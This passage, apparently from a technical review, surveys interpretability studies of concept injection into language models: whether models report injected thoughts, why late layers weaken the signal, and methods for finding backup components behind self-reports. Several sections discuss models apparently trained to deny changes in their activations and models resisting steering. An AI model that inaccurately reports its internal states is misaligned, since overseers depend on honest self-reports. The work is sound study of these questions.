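The injection layer alone can determine whether a model appears able to report. In OLMo, moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 cut the model's accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%, while the probe still reached 83.1%. Hahami and colleagues found that performance fell to chance when they injected beyond about layer 8. Their logit lens results showed the right answer emerging slowly after an injection at layer 2. In a version with five sentences, logit lens accuracy was 28% at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. An injection at layer 16 would leave much less of the network to compute the answer.

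The localisation tasks also don't test whether the model detects an injection. Hahami and colleagues began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, so the model only had to fill in the sentence number. Supplying the opening can make a large difference. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, a 2026 paper, studied Mamba models, which process text partly or wholly through a running memory instead of attention. It began the reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and let the model complete the concept. After an injection of "lightning", that word ranked first among all possible next tokens, compared with 18,967th or lower without an injection. With this opening, one of the two models named 93 of 99 injected concepts. These results don't show that the models would have noticed the injection unprompted.

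Model size may also matter, since Lederman and Mahowald's two models have 235 and 405 billion parameters and gave no false positives in 80 control trials. But these studies also differ in injection layer, strength and question, so we cannot attribute their disagreement to any one of these differences.

### Signals that weaken in the last layers

In some models, the signal favors "yes" in earlier layers but weakens in the late layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the probability the logit lens gave "yes" was near 100% before it dropped in the late layers, and the model usually answered no. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where their larger models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell in the late layers.

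There are at least three possible reasons. Later components could cancel the signal by writing in the opposite direction. They could also add so much other content that normalisation shrinks the signal's share of the residual stream. Or the model could be biased toward denying that its activations have changed, which raises the "no" logit whether or not anyone has injected a concept. The made-up example below gives the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit.

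| | No injection | Injection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few layers before the end | −1 | 5 | 6 |
| Output after cancellation | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Output after fivefold dilution | −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Output after a fixed push of 6 towards "no" | −7 | −1 | 6 |

Dilution alone can weaken a "yes" but cannot turn it into a "no", because it scales the margin without changing its sign. A fixed push can reverse the answer without changing the difference in margin between the two runs. An experimenter who plots only probabilities would see the signal appear to fade even though nothing has removed it. In the last row, the probability of "yes" is 27% with an injection and 0.1% without, a gap of 27 percentage points, compared with 72 points a few layers earlier.

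To separate these explanations, one could measure, in logits, how much the injected and uninjected runs differ before and after normalisation. One could also freeze the last few layers at their uninjected outputs during an injected run. If these layers cancel the signal, freezing them should restore the "yes". If they add a fixed push towards "no", freezing them should change nothing, because their output is the same in both runs. If "yes" became less likely, the layers must have been passing on evidence of the injection, as the gate features in Gemma 3 27B do when they turn off. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues observed where the signal fades but did not intervene on the layers involved.

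When they asked the model to pick the concept from a numbered list in another experiment, information about the right number also peaked around layers 61 to 62 and then dropped. It isn't obvious why a habit of denying injections would weaken a choice between numbers, so late layers may weaken strong predictions of any kind. In the model where McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect, several late MLPs normally lowered the logit of the leading token.

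Such late opposition would also hide part of an ablation's effect, as anti-erasure does in next-word prediction, but nobody has measured this for self-reports.

### Is it a habit of denial?

The best evidence for learned denial is how much prompts can change the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen a document that explains how a model could access its earlier states and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. An injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3% without the document and from 0.8% to 39.9% with it. The injection covered the document too, so the vector had more tokens to act on, but filler text of the same length had only a minor effect with this wording of the question.

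The document must change how strongly the injection affects the answer, rather than just remove a fixed push towards "no". In uninjected runs, it multiplied the odds of "yes" by about four. The same multiplier in injected runs would have raised the probability of "yes" from 0.3% to about 1.2%, but it rose to 39.9%. Such a change would fit a gate that blocks evidence more or less firmly depending on the prompt, or earlier layers that process the injected text differently when the document precedes it.

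The document also helped Qwen2.5-72B, but it reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In the smaller Qwen, a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked well even without a document. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that this wording may not trigger a trained denial. They also note that the injected concept could make something seem salient even if the model doesn't recognise an injection.

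In Gemma 3 27B, removing the refusal direction made reports much more common, which is stronger evidence because it intervenes on the suspected cause. But denial cannot explain every missing report. OLMo answered at chance after 8.4 billion training tokens, long before any assistant training could have taught it to deny having thoughts. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* also tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had modified to remove its trained denial of feelings. This model tended to report a non-emotional change in every condition, including trials without an injection, and still did not name the pain.

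In these cases the model may lack any component that turns the signal into the right words. The pain study makes this fairly likely for the models it tested. At the last layer before the report, a probe could still read the condition with 99.5% balanced accuracy in Llama and 84% in Qwen. Adding the pain vector at the token where the report begins, after any of seven layers, also did not make the models answer "pain", so the problem was not just that the signal failed to reach that position.

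Fine-tuning can connect a signal in the activations to the model's report. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injected concepts. After training, Qwen2.5-32B detected 95.5% of injected concepts that were absent from the training, up from 7.9%, with no false positives. In Gemma 2 9B, different concept vectors turned towards one shared direction as they passed through the layers. Their average cosine similarity with that direction (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) rose from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the last layer. The similarity did not jump at any single layer, and ablating small groups of attention heads hardly changed detection.

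The untrained Gemma transforms the vectors in a similarly predictable way, but the direction it produces does not trigger a report even in the trained model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa infer that fine-tuning redirected an existing process towards a new readout. A circuit found in a model trained to report may therefore not exist in the original model. The trained skill transferred well to vectors that pointed roughly the same way as those in training, but the model missed nearly all the others, so it had not learned to notice disturbances in general.

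A signal can also appear in a different report from the one the experimenter is looking for. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injected concepts that conflicted with a picture into a model that processes both images and text. It also replaced the picture's activations with those of a plain gray image from a chosen layer onwards. When the replacement started at layer 5 or 15, the model correctly reported an injected thought in about 33% of trials, nearly as often as with a gray image throughout. When it started at layer 25 or later, the model did so in less than 3% of trials, and in 69% to 77% it said that the concept was visible in the picture, so a test that asked only about thoughts would have recorded the signal as missing.

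### Does the network push back against an injection?

If a network can restore an output after an ablation, it might also undo an injection. That would remove the disturbance the model is supposed to report and could therefore suppress the report, whereas repairing an ablation preserves the report and hides the importance of the ablated part.

Hahami and colleagues argue that Llama 3.1 8B actively weakens injected vectors. After an injection, the residual stream gradually became more similar in direction to the uninjected stream, and the difference between the two shrank along the injected vector. The growing similarity is weak evidence, because the stream gets longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length would affect its direction less and less anyway. The shrinking difference is stronger evidence, because the residual stream is a sum, so at an injected position the vector stays in it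 at full length unless later components write in the opposite direction.

Even so, later components may appear to cancel the injected vector without responding to it specifically. The injection makes the original content a smaller share of what these components receive, so they may write less of their normal output. If that output points partly along the injected vector, the reduction looks like cancellation. Components could also move the signal from one direction to another, as the rotation in Gemma 2 9B suggests, possibly without losing any information. Injecting random vectors of the same length and tracking how well a probe can read the injection would help distinguish these cases.

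Some steering methods are designed on the assumption that later layers will compensate for an added vector. *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds vectors at several successive layers to prevent this. But repeated injections would also overcome dilution, so their success would not show that the network was cancelling anything.

The most striking recoveries are visible in the text. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.3 70B ordinary questions while steering it towards an unrelated topic at every token of its reply. In one trial, it began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation. It restarted and improved in 3.8% of replies, compared with under 1% for four smaller models. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials.

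A steered model that restarts an off-topic reply may be reacting to the text it has already written rather than detecting the injection. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of such replies to an unsteered copy of the model, it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. The restart can therefore be explained without an internal signal. The same problem can affect any injection experiment that grades a long reply.

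The text after the restart is harder to explain. Steered text with no helpful beginning scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance. When the experimenters supplied an on-topic beginning of matching length, the steered continuation scored 30.4, while the text after the model's own corrections scored 54.5. The wording of the model's corrections may simply have kept the text on topic better than the supplied beginning did. But internal features also seem to contribute. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas disabling random features of similar activity did not reduce them.

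McKenzie and colleagues distinguish this spoken recovery from the Hydra effect, in which the model compensates silently. Their results don't show that anything cancelled the vector, since a model can return to its topic while the vector remains in the residual stream. Detecting an injection also doesn't protect a model from it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's trained models were more easily steered into wrong answers than the originals. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate of successful steering rose from 14.1% to 39.6%, partly because the trained model stayed coherent under strong steering.

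### When "yes" is not a detection

A model can also say it detected an injection only because the injection has disturbed its answers in general. Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected an injected thought. With the same injections, they also asked it factual questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Their strongest injection at layer 0 raised the margin of "yes" over "no" by 3.19 logits on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

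Hahami and colleagues' first measure made this look like detection because it counted any rise above the baseline as a success, which gave an accuracy of 97.3%. Without an injection, the margin on the detection question was −3.96, so a rise of 3.19 left it at −0.77, and "no" was still the more likely answer on average. Only the comparison with the factual questions showed that the rise had nothing to do with detection.

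Counting answers can produce the opposite mistake. *Introspection or entropy?* points out that a shift in logits may not show up in the answers when the model starts out very sure. Suppose an injection adds 3 to the logit margin of "yes" over "no" on every question. On a detection question that starts at −2, the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 73%. On a question about a flat Earth that starts at −12, it rises from 0.0006% to 0.012%, so the model would still almost never say yes. The effect would seem specific to detection, although the injection shifted the margin equally on both questions.

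This weakens Lindsey's control with unrelated questions, and a similar one by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts below 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong. The largest shift on the injection question was still higher, at 39.1 points, though with some prompts the shift was larger on the difficult questions. A fair comparison needs unrelated questions with about the same starting margin as the injection question.

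The bias does not explain all reports. When Lederman and Mahowald asked simple questions whose answer is no, injection made "yes" less likely relative to "no" in the logit lens, the opposite of its effect on the detection question. They then tried absurd questions worded more like the detection question. At layer 30 and a strength of 6, Qwen3-235B reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies and affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It affirmed an injection into itself more often than it affirmed either of these claims. At many other layers, however, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

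*Introspection or entropy?* also asked models about one concept while injecting a very different one. None of the 14 models said yes significantly more readily when the two matched. This result bears mainly on whether models can identify the concept, though the post treats it as evidence against introspection. A model that could tell only that something was wrong, as Lederman and Mahowald think happens, would answer yes in both cases. The results were less clear when the question was reversed to ask whether the trial was a control without an injection. A model that detects the injection should move towards "no", but Qwen-14B moved strongly towards "yes".

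The bias complicates localisation because an ablation can reduce detection without affecting a detector. If a layer passes on a general disturbance that weakens every firm "no", replacing its output with the value from a run without the injection will also make "yes" less common on the detection question. The experimenter can check for this by repeating the ablation on an unrelated question with a similar starting margin and comparing the two changes in logits.

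## How can hidden backup components be found?

Unlike a probe, an intervention can show which components a report depends on. But to interpret the result, an experimenter needs to know which other components could compensate for the one removed. Testing every combination is not feasible. In Gemma 3 27B, the 24 attention layers after an injection at layer 37 alone form 276 pairs and almost 17 million possible groups. Several methods narrow the search, but their developers tested most of them only on next-word prediction and similar tasks, not on self-reports.

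### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues start from a primary set, the components that an experimenter already believes produce the behaviour. They then look for components that become more important once this set is gone:

1. Remove each candidate alone from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the whole primary set and record the new output.
3. With the primary set still removed, remove each candidate again and measure the further change.
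4. Rank the candidates by how much the second change exceeds the first.

Write $z_M$ for the logits after removing a set of components $M$, and $E$ for the size of a change in the logits. The score of candidate $u$ for primary set $S$ is

$$\mathrm{growth}_u(S) = E(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - E(z_{\emptyset} - z_{\{u\}}).$$

A head scores 0 if removing it causes a change of 5 in both conditions, however important it is. A head whose effect rises from 0.2 to 2 scores 1.8.

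To compute $E$, Gong and colleagues take the variance of the logit changes over the whole vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability under the intact model, and average the result over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore doesn't affect $E$, just as it doesn't affect the probabilities. A change confined to very unlikely tokens has little effect on $E$. The experimenter does not need to specify the right answer.

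The method needs no gradients and takes $2n + 2$ forward passes per prompt for $n$ candidates, or 284 for the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

### How well it finds known backups

The three name movers were the primary set on the task about Mary and John. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) for ranking the eight documented backups above other heads. GradDrop is a gradient method explained below.

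| Score | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in the GradDrop score | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since GradDrop does almost as well when used the same way. The choice of primary set also matters. The AUC fell to 0.40 with the wrong sets of three heads, even though they were equally damaging.

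One score ranks heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers across prompts. It requires no removal and reached 0.93, compared with 0.665 for the best intact-model score in the table, so backups are easier to find than the table suggests. The score works because the backups resemble the name movers, and it might fail for a backup that is inactive in the intact model or works differently.

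The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference set without removing any heads. They chose five heads that attend to and copy names but contribute little in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation found these with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for removing each head alone.

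The top of the list can be unreliable even when the AUC is high. Only four of the eight highest-ranked heads are documented backups, though the others may also take part in the repair. To check this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the top eight heads at their intact outputs. The answer margin fell by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads (with a standard deviation of 0.37) and 0.57 for the documented backups. However, freezing the eight heads that GradDrop ranked highest in the intact model lowered the margin by 1.36, although none is a documented backup. A large drop therefore shows that the frozen heads matter after the removal, but not that they are the missing backups.

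In another test, Gong and colleagues checked whether a circuit responds to damage as the full model does. They kept only the circuit's heads active, removed the name movers, and compared the resulting change in the margin with the change in the full model. The gap between the two changes, which they call incompleteness, was 0.47 for the circuit without backups. Adding the top eight heads reduced it to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at 0.50. Adding instead eight heads chosen only for their large effects after the removal reduced it to 0.18, though only one of those eight was a documented backup.

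The method is less convincing outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues tested four primary sets in GPT-2 small with three prompt formats each. After removing each primary set, they froze one head at a time and used the resulting loss to measure that head's repair. The rank correlation between growth and repair was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. It was about 0.20 for the name movers and 0.03 for heads that detect repeated words. The growth score therefore only weakly indicates how much repair a head carries.

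They also removed the four strongest induction heads in eight other models, together with ten more heads chosen by each method. Removing the ten chosen by conditional co-ablation always did more damage than removing random ones, 6.7 times as much on average. For GradDrop, which was applied only to the intact models, the average was 6.9 times. This test may reveal little about backups, since Rushing and Nanda saw no sign that later components compensate for induction heads.

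### What growth in importance can miss

Conditional co-ablation looks for components whose effect grows, so it can miss repair from components whose effect shrinks. Head 10.7, for example, normally lowers the right name's logit but stops doing so once the name movers are removed. This change helps the answer greatly, but the size of the head's effect falls, so the growth score should rank it low. Gong and colleagues also tried ranking heads by the growth in their direct effect on the margin. This ranking often included head 10.7, and freezing its top eight heads lowered the margin by 1.62, compared with 0.90 for the original ranking. Varying the dose, as in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, would also reveal such a head.

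A component's effect can also grow without the component responding to the removal. In the made-up model with two evidence carriers, each carrier's effect grows once the other is removed, although its own activity stays the same. To distinguish this overlap from self-repair, the experimenter would have to check whether the component's output changes after the removal.

The method can also miss backups that can replace each other. It removes candidates one at a time, so after the primary set is gone, each of two interchangeable backups could compensate for the loss of the other, just as two interchangeable primaries do in the intact model. The experimenter can add the best candidates to the primary set and repeat the search without redoing the first set of measurements, which saves almost half the work.

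Finally, errors in the primary set affect the result. An incomplete set did little harm on the task about Mary and John, where a single name mover gave an AUC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads did more harm, lowering the AUC to 0.92 when one was added to the three name movers and to 0.74 when four were added.

### Gradients and cancelling effects

Removing components one by one becomes expensive when there are very many of them. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model can have 2.7 billion separate neuron activations. Attribution patching estimates the effects of replacing each of them with two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates how the output responds to a tiny change in each component. If $n$ is a component's value in the run with the behaviour and $n'$ its value in the other run, the estimated effect on the output $Y$ is

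$$\hat I(n) = (n' - n) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial n}.$$

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that gradient-based estimates can miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 2 to a logit directly, and a later layer responds by subtracting 1.8. The total effect is 0.2. If the gradient-based estimate of the subtraction is 2 instead of 1.8, the estimated total is zero, and the component drops out of the ranking.

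Their correction, GradDrop, runs the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. This has the same effect on the estimate as freezing the layer. With $L$ layers and $\hat I_\ell$ for the estimate when layer $\ell$ is blocked, the score on one pair of prompts is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |\hat I_\ell(n)|.$$

In the example, blocking the layer that compensates gives an estimate of 2. If the model has 12 layers and the estimate is zero whenever any other layer is blocked, the score is 2/11, or about 0.18. The component's score is no longer zero, but it still ranks far below a component with an uncompensated effect of 2.

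Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on Pythia models. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, it corrected severe underestimates of three neurons' effects on a prompt about Barcelona and Spain. Two of these neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect from cancellation, but the third had no direct effect. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation often depended on the prompt.

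GradDrop was designed to predict the result of an ordinary ablation, which self-repair distorts, rather than to find backups. Kramár and colleagues suggest that it may also partly correct for that distortion. But they recommend checking the highest-ranked components by patching them, and a component with a perfect backup would fail that check. Their test for missed components has the same limitation. It patches random groups of components to put an upper limit on the effect that any remaining component has on its own, and a backup can make that effect small.

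### Attention that shifts to equivalent tokens

Gradients can also be misleading inside an attention head. A function called softmax turns the head's scores for earlier tokens into weights that add up to 1. If one token already has nearly all the weight, a tiny change in its score hardly affects the weights, but a large change could redistribute them. Kramár and colleagues correct for this by recalculating the weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. For the attention components on the Barcelona prompt, this helped more than GradDrop did.

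Another problem arises when several tokens carry the same information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attention head that gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If the experimenter blocks the first token, softmax moves all its weight to the second, and the output is still 1. The output changes only if the experimenter blocks both tokens.

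The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Let $a_j$ be the score of token $j$, $s_j$ its weight, and $g_j$ how strongly the output $Y$ responds to that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k).$$

If all the tokens with substantial weight affect the output equally, the differences $g_j - g_k$ are zero for those tokens, so the gradient is close to zero. Edin and colleagues found an average of 65 to 1,200 such cases per input, depending on the model and dataset, though the count also varies with the thresholds they chose.

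They make three changes to the backward pass. First, they recalculate softmax at a higher temperature to spread the weights more evenly. If the third token's score is 5 lower than the other two, its weight is 0.3%, and doubling the temperature raises it to 3.9%. Since this token does not carry the same information, its larger weight keeps the gradient from vanishing. Second, they freeze the normalisation factors. Third, they halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, because the ordinary gradient counts that input twice.

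On a benchmark for finding circuits, the combined method averaged 2.13 on a measure of how well the selected parts preserve the model's performance. The next best method with results on every task averaged 1.56. The combined method scored about the same as an existing method on a second measure, which tests how closely the selected parts match the full model's behaviour. The softmax correction may explain only a small part of the gain. In separate tests of which input words matter, leaving out the correction usually changed the results less than leaving out either of the other two changes.

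Edin and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an intervention affects all the interchangeable tokens together. If it affects only one of them, the ordinary gradient correctly shows little effect.

Lindsey's concept injection method adds the same vector at many tokens, which may make those tokens interchangeable. A head that could read the vector at one token could probably read it at others. Blocking its attention to a single token might therefore change nothing, even if the report depends on that head, since its attention can shift to the other tokens. Replacing the head's whole output avoids this problem because it also replaces whatever the head reads from those other tokens.

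### Removing groups and testing in both directions

Removing a group of components together requires no special score and directly tests whether they matter jointly. But the experimenter has to guess the group, and a large loss may come from damage to something unrelated. In one of Gong and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 small still chose the right name 71% of the time after they removed the name movers and the documented backups. When they instead removed the name movers and the eight heads that GradDrop ranked highest, none of which was a documented backup, this fell to 18%. Choosing the group by damage alone would therefore have favored the one with no documented backups.

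Comparing noising with denoising finds some interchangeable components without having to guess which ones belong together. Chen and colleagues added this comparison to three existing search methods. Removing the circuits found this way damaged performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined search missed fewer alternatives. The results also depended less on the random starting point. However, the circuits from both kinds of search reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well when everything outside them was inactive.

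The combined search costs about twice as much as the original and still misses silent backups.

### Choosing a less disruptive replacement

Some of the loss after an ablation comes from the replacement value rather than from the missing information. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deletion, which takes away information about the input, from spoofing, in which the replacement gives later components false or contradictory information. To reduce spoofing, they replace component $A$ with the constant

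$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big),$$

where $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction for input $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is its prediction when the component is fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. They search for the constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's average. In theory, no other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage.

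On the task about Mary and John, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Its ranking of components also agreed well with the ranking from replacing each component's value with its value on a sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

Optimal ablation does not reveal backups and may even make them harder to find. It replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage to the model's performance, and that constant can be one that lets the backups work without interference. Li and Janson want to know how well the model could do without a component, which includes how well backups compensate for its loss. Measuring what the component normally contributes requires a different test.

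Applying the method to self-reports would also require choosing the trials carefully. If every trial contained an injection, the best constant might be one that signals an injection to later components. The model would keep reporting injections, and a component essential for detection would look unnecessary. Mixing injected and uninjected trials would prevent this, because no single constant could give the right signal in both. Self-report studies can already use values from uninjected runs of the same text, so they probably have less spoofing to remove.

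### Which methods suit self-reports?

The table compares what each method requires and what it can miss. It includes the jointly learned masks that Zou and colleagues used to select their gate heads.

| Method | Needed in advance | Can miss | Used on self-reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | A correct primary set | Weakened opposition, backups that replace each other | No |
| GradDrop and corrected backpropagation | A single measure of the output | Silent backups, responses that only large changes trigger | No |
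| Group removal | A guess at the group | Groups nobody tries | Yes |
| Noising and denoising | Two matched runs | Silent backups | Yes, but not to classify connections |
| Optimal ablation | A trained constant for each component | Components with good backups | No |
| Jointly learned mask | A measure to optimise and a group size | Other groups that work equally well | Yes |

The last column reflects published work up to late 2026. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues restored groups of gate features and evidence carriers, but chose the members of each group by their individual scores. Other researchers select components without testing for redundancy. For instance, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) fine-tunes models to report on their own activations, picks four heads whose activity is linked to the reports, and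 plots how their attention to the injected token changes with the injection. Some heads responded to injections in only one direction and others in both. Such plots help explain what a head reads, but they can't show whether another head would take over.

Conditional co-ablation would take little compute to try on Gemma 3 27B. With the layer-45 MLP as the primary set, scoring the other 47 attention and MLP layers after the injection would take 96 forward passes per prompt. The experimenter would replace outputs with their values from a run without the injection instead of zeros. Measuring the margin between "yes" and "no" would also be better than measuring the whole output distribution, because removing a component could change the probability of the injected concept's name without affecting detection.

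Hidden backups are hard to find mainly because the primary set for self-reports is still provisional. The layer-45 MLP has the largest individual effect, but most detections still occur without it, and repair may have distorted the ranking that identified it. The gate heads are also uncertain because the masks that switch reports on and off share only about half of their heads. Some of the heads they don't share may be unrelated to the normal mechanism, and others may be the backups that the experimenter hopes to find, which can't appear among the candidates if they are already in the primary set.

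## How can one test whether a layer carries the report?

No published study of self-reports has run all the tests that self-repair makes necessary on a single layer. The experiment proposed here would do so by combining methods that researchers have used separately, often on other tasks. X is the layer under test, and B is the set of components suspected of backing it up. In Gemma 3 27B, X could be the layer-45 MLP, and B could be the top candidates from conditional co-ablation, a method for finding components that matter more once X is removed.

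### Fixing the injection and the readout

The experimenter first chooses an injection layer and strength, with concepts that are left out of the later tests. The detection rate must have room to rise as well as fall, and the replies must stay coherent. Lederman and Mahowald kept only strengths at which at least 5% of replies were coherent at every layer and detection peaked at 25% or more, which left strengths 7 to 10 for Llama. A localisation experiment should use a much higher coherence threshold, because ablations can damage the text further.

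Unreadable answers can also distort the result. In Ferrara's larger test, the score for telling altered from unaltered runs (0 is chance) was 0.004 when pairs with unreadable answers were dropped and −0.122 when those answers were counted as reporting nothing. Measuring the logit of "yes" minus that of "no" at the first token of the answer largely avoids this problem, because every run then gives a number.

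*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B, though not in Qwen3-235B. It therefore seems safer to keep Lindsey's question, without forcing the first token to be "yes" or "no", and check that the first-token margin predicts the full replies, both in the intact model and after each ablation.

The injection should cover the prompt and stop before the reply, so that all runs contain identical text up to the point of measurement. Freezing requires this because once two replies differ by a word, activations recorded during one no longer correspond to those in the other.

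### Removing the layer's response and restoring it

Noising removes X's response to the injection by replacing X's output in an injected run with its output from an uninjected run. The prompt is the same for every concept, so one uninjected run is enough for all of them. Denoising then puts X's output from an injected run into an uninjected run and tests whether the margin rises.

A failed restoration is only weak evidence that a layer doesn't carry the report. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models prompts whose worked examples had scrambled answers, such as English words paired with the wrong Spanish ones. They copied in the final token's activation from a correct prompt. Copying it at one layer gave less than 2% of the improvement from copying it at that layer and all later ones. Evidently, the right activation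 at one layer can have little effect while later layers still receive the wrong context. Restoring X in an uninjected run could fail for the same reason, though the paper's tasks did not involve self-report.

Using a larger value than normal would not solve this. The steering vectors that worked in Shih and colleagues' tests were 77 times as large as the typical natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as large in a Llama model. An exaggerated version of X's output might likewise produce reports by a route the model doesn't normally use.

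### Removing the layer together with suspected backups

Next, the experimenter removes X and B separately and together, always using their values from the uninjected run. The table gives invented results.

| X | B | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 40% |
| Removed | Free to respond | 25% |
| Intact | Removed | 39% |
| Removed | Removed | 8% |
| Removed | Frozen at its intact value | 14% |

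Removing B alone causes a 1-point drop, so an experimenter who tested components one at a time would probably dismiss it. Removing X alone causes a 15-point drop, but removing both causes a 32-point drop, twice the sum of the separate drops. Once X is gone, then, removing B causes a further drop of 17 points.

The last row shows how much of this comes from a change in B. The "intact value" is B's output in the injected run before X was removed. When B is held at that value, removing X lowers detection to 14% instead of 25%, so B's response had added back 11 points. An ordinary ablation of X would therefore show a loss of 15 points instead of 26.

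The other 6 of B's 17 points come from output that B was already producing. That output contributed only 1 point while X was working, which suggests that X and B partly overlap even when B does not respond. The increase could also be a side effect of measuring in percentages.

### Why percentages are not enough

The first four results in the table could occur even if X and B did not affect each other. Suppose the model says "yes" whenever the margin is above zero, and that removing X always lowers the margin by 3 and removing B always lowers it by 1. Suppose also that the margin is between 0 and 1 for 1% of concepts, between 1 and 3 for 14%, between 3 and 4 for 17%, and above 4 for 8%. Detection is then 40% in the intact model, 25% without X, 39% without B and 8% without both. The joint loss is large only because many concepts have margins between 3 and 4. Freezing B while removing X would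 then leave detection at 25%, so the 14% in the table is better evidence of backup than the joint loss is.

Floors and ceilings cause a similar problem when the model samples its answer. In the next invented example, removing either component lowers the margin by 2, and removing both lowers it by 4.

| Intact margin | Intact detection | One removed | Both removed | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
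|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 27% | 44 points | 68 points |
| −1 | 27% | 5% | 1% | 44 points | 26 points |

Neither row shows an interaction when measured in logits, though the first looks like backup and the second looks like two steps that depend on each other. In the second row, one removal brings detection almost to zero, so a second removal can lower it only slightly. A floor can therefore hide real backup as well as create a false interaction.

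Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero whenever the output is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the component and one that depends only on what bypasses it. The logit margin can have this form even when the detection rate calculated from it does not. The experimenter should therefore report both, and look at individual concepts as well as the average.

Repeating the tests with X moved only partway to its uninjected value would show whether B responds gradually or only past a threshold.

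### Path patching and the cost of freezing

An ordinary ablation of X changes what every later component receives. Path patching changes it for one receiver at a time. If $z_R$ is the residual stream that receiver $R$ reads in the injected run, the experimenter gives $R$

$$z_R' = z_R - x_{\text{inj}} + x_{\text{clean}},$$

where $x_{\text{inj}}$ and $x_{\text{clean}}$ are X's outputs with and without the injection. All other components still receive $x_{\text{inj}}$.

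To test whether X acts through a particular later MLP, the experimenter would:

1. Record every component's output in the injected run.
2. Change X's contribution to that MLP's input, keep everything between them frozen, and record the MLP's new output.
3. Put this output into another injected run and measure the margin.

If all later components are frozen in the last step, the change in the margin measures only this route from X to the answer. Otherwise, it also includes the effects of their responses to the MLP.

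Miller and colleagues point out that the number of complete paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In Gemma 3 27B, 32 attention and MLP layers follow the layer-45 MLP. A path can pass through any subset of them, which gives about 4 billion paths even at a single token position. The experimenter therefore has to choose a few plausible paths in advance.

Freezing stops later components from compensating for the loss of X, but it puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself. In the worked example, B produces the output it would if X were working, while the rest of the network receives a stream without X's signal. Some of the extra loss could come from that mismatch rather than from the missing response.

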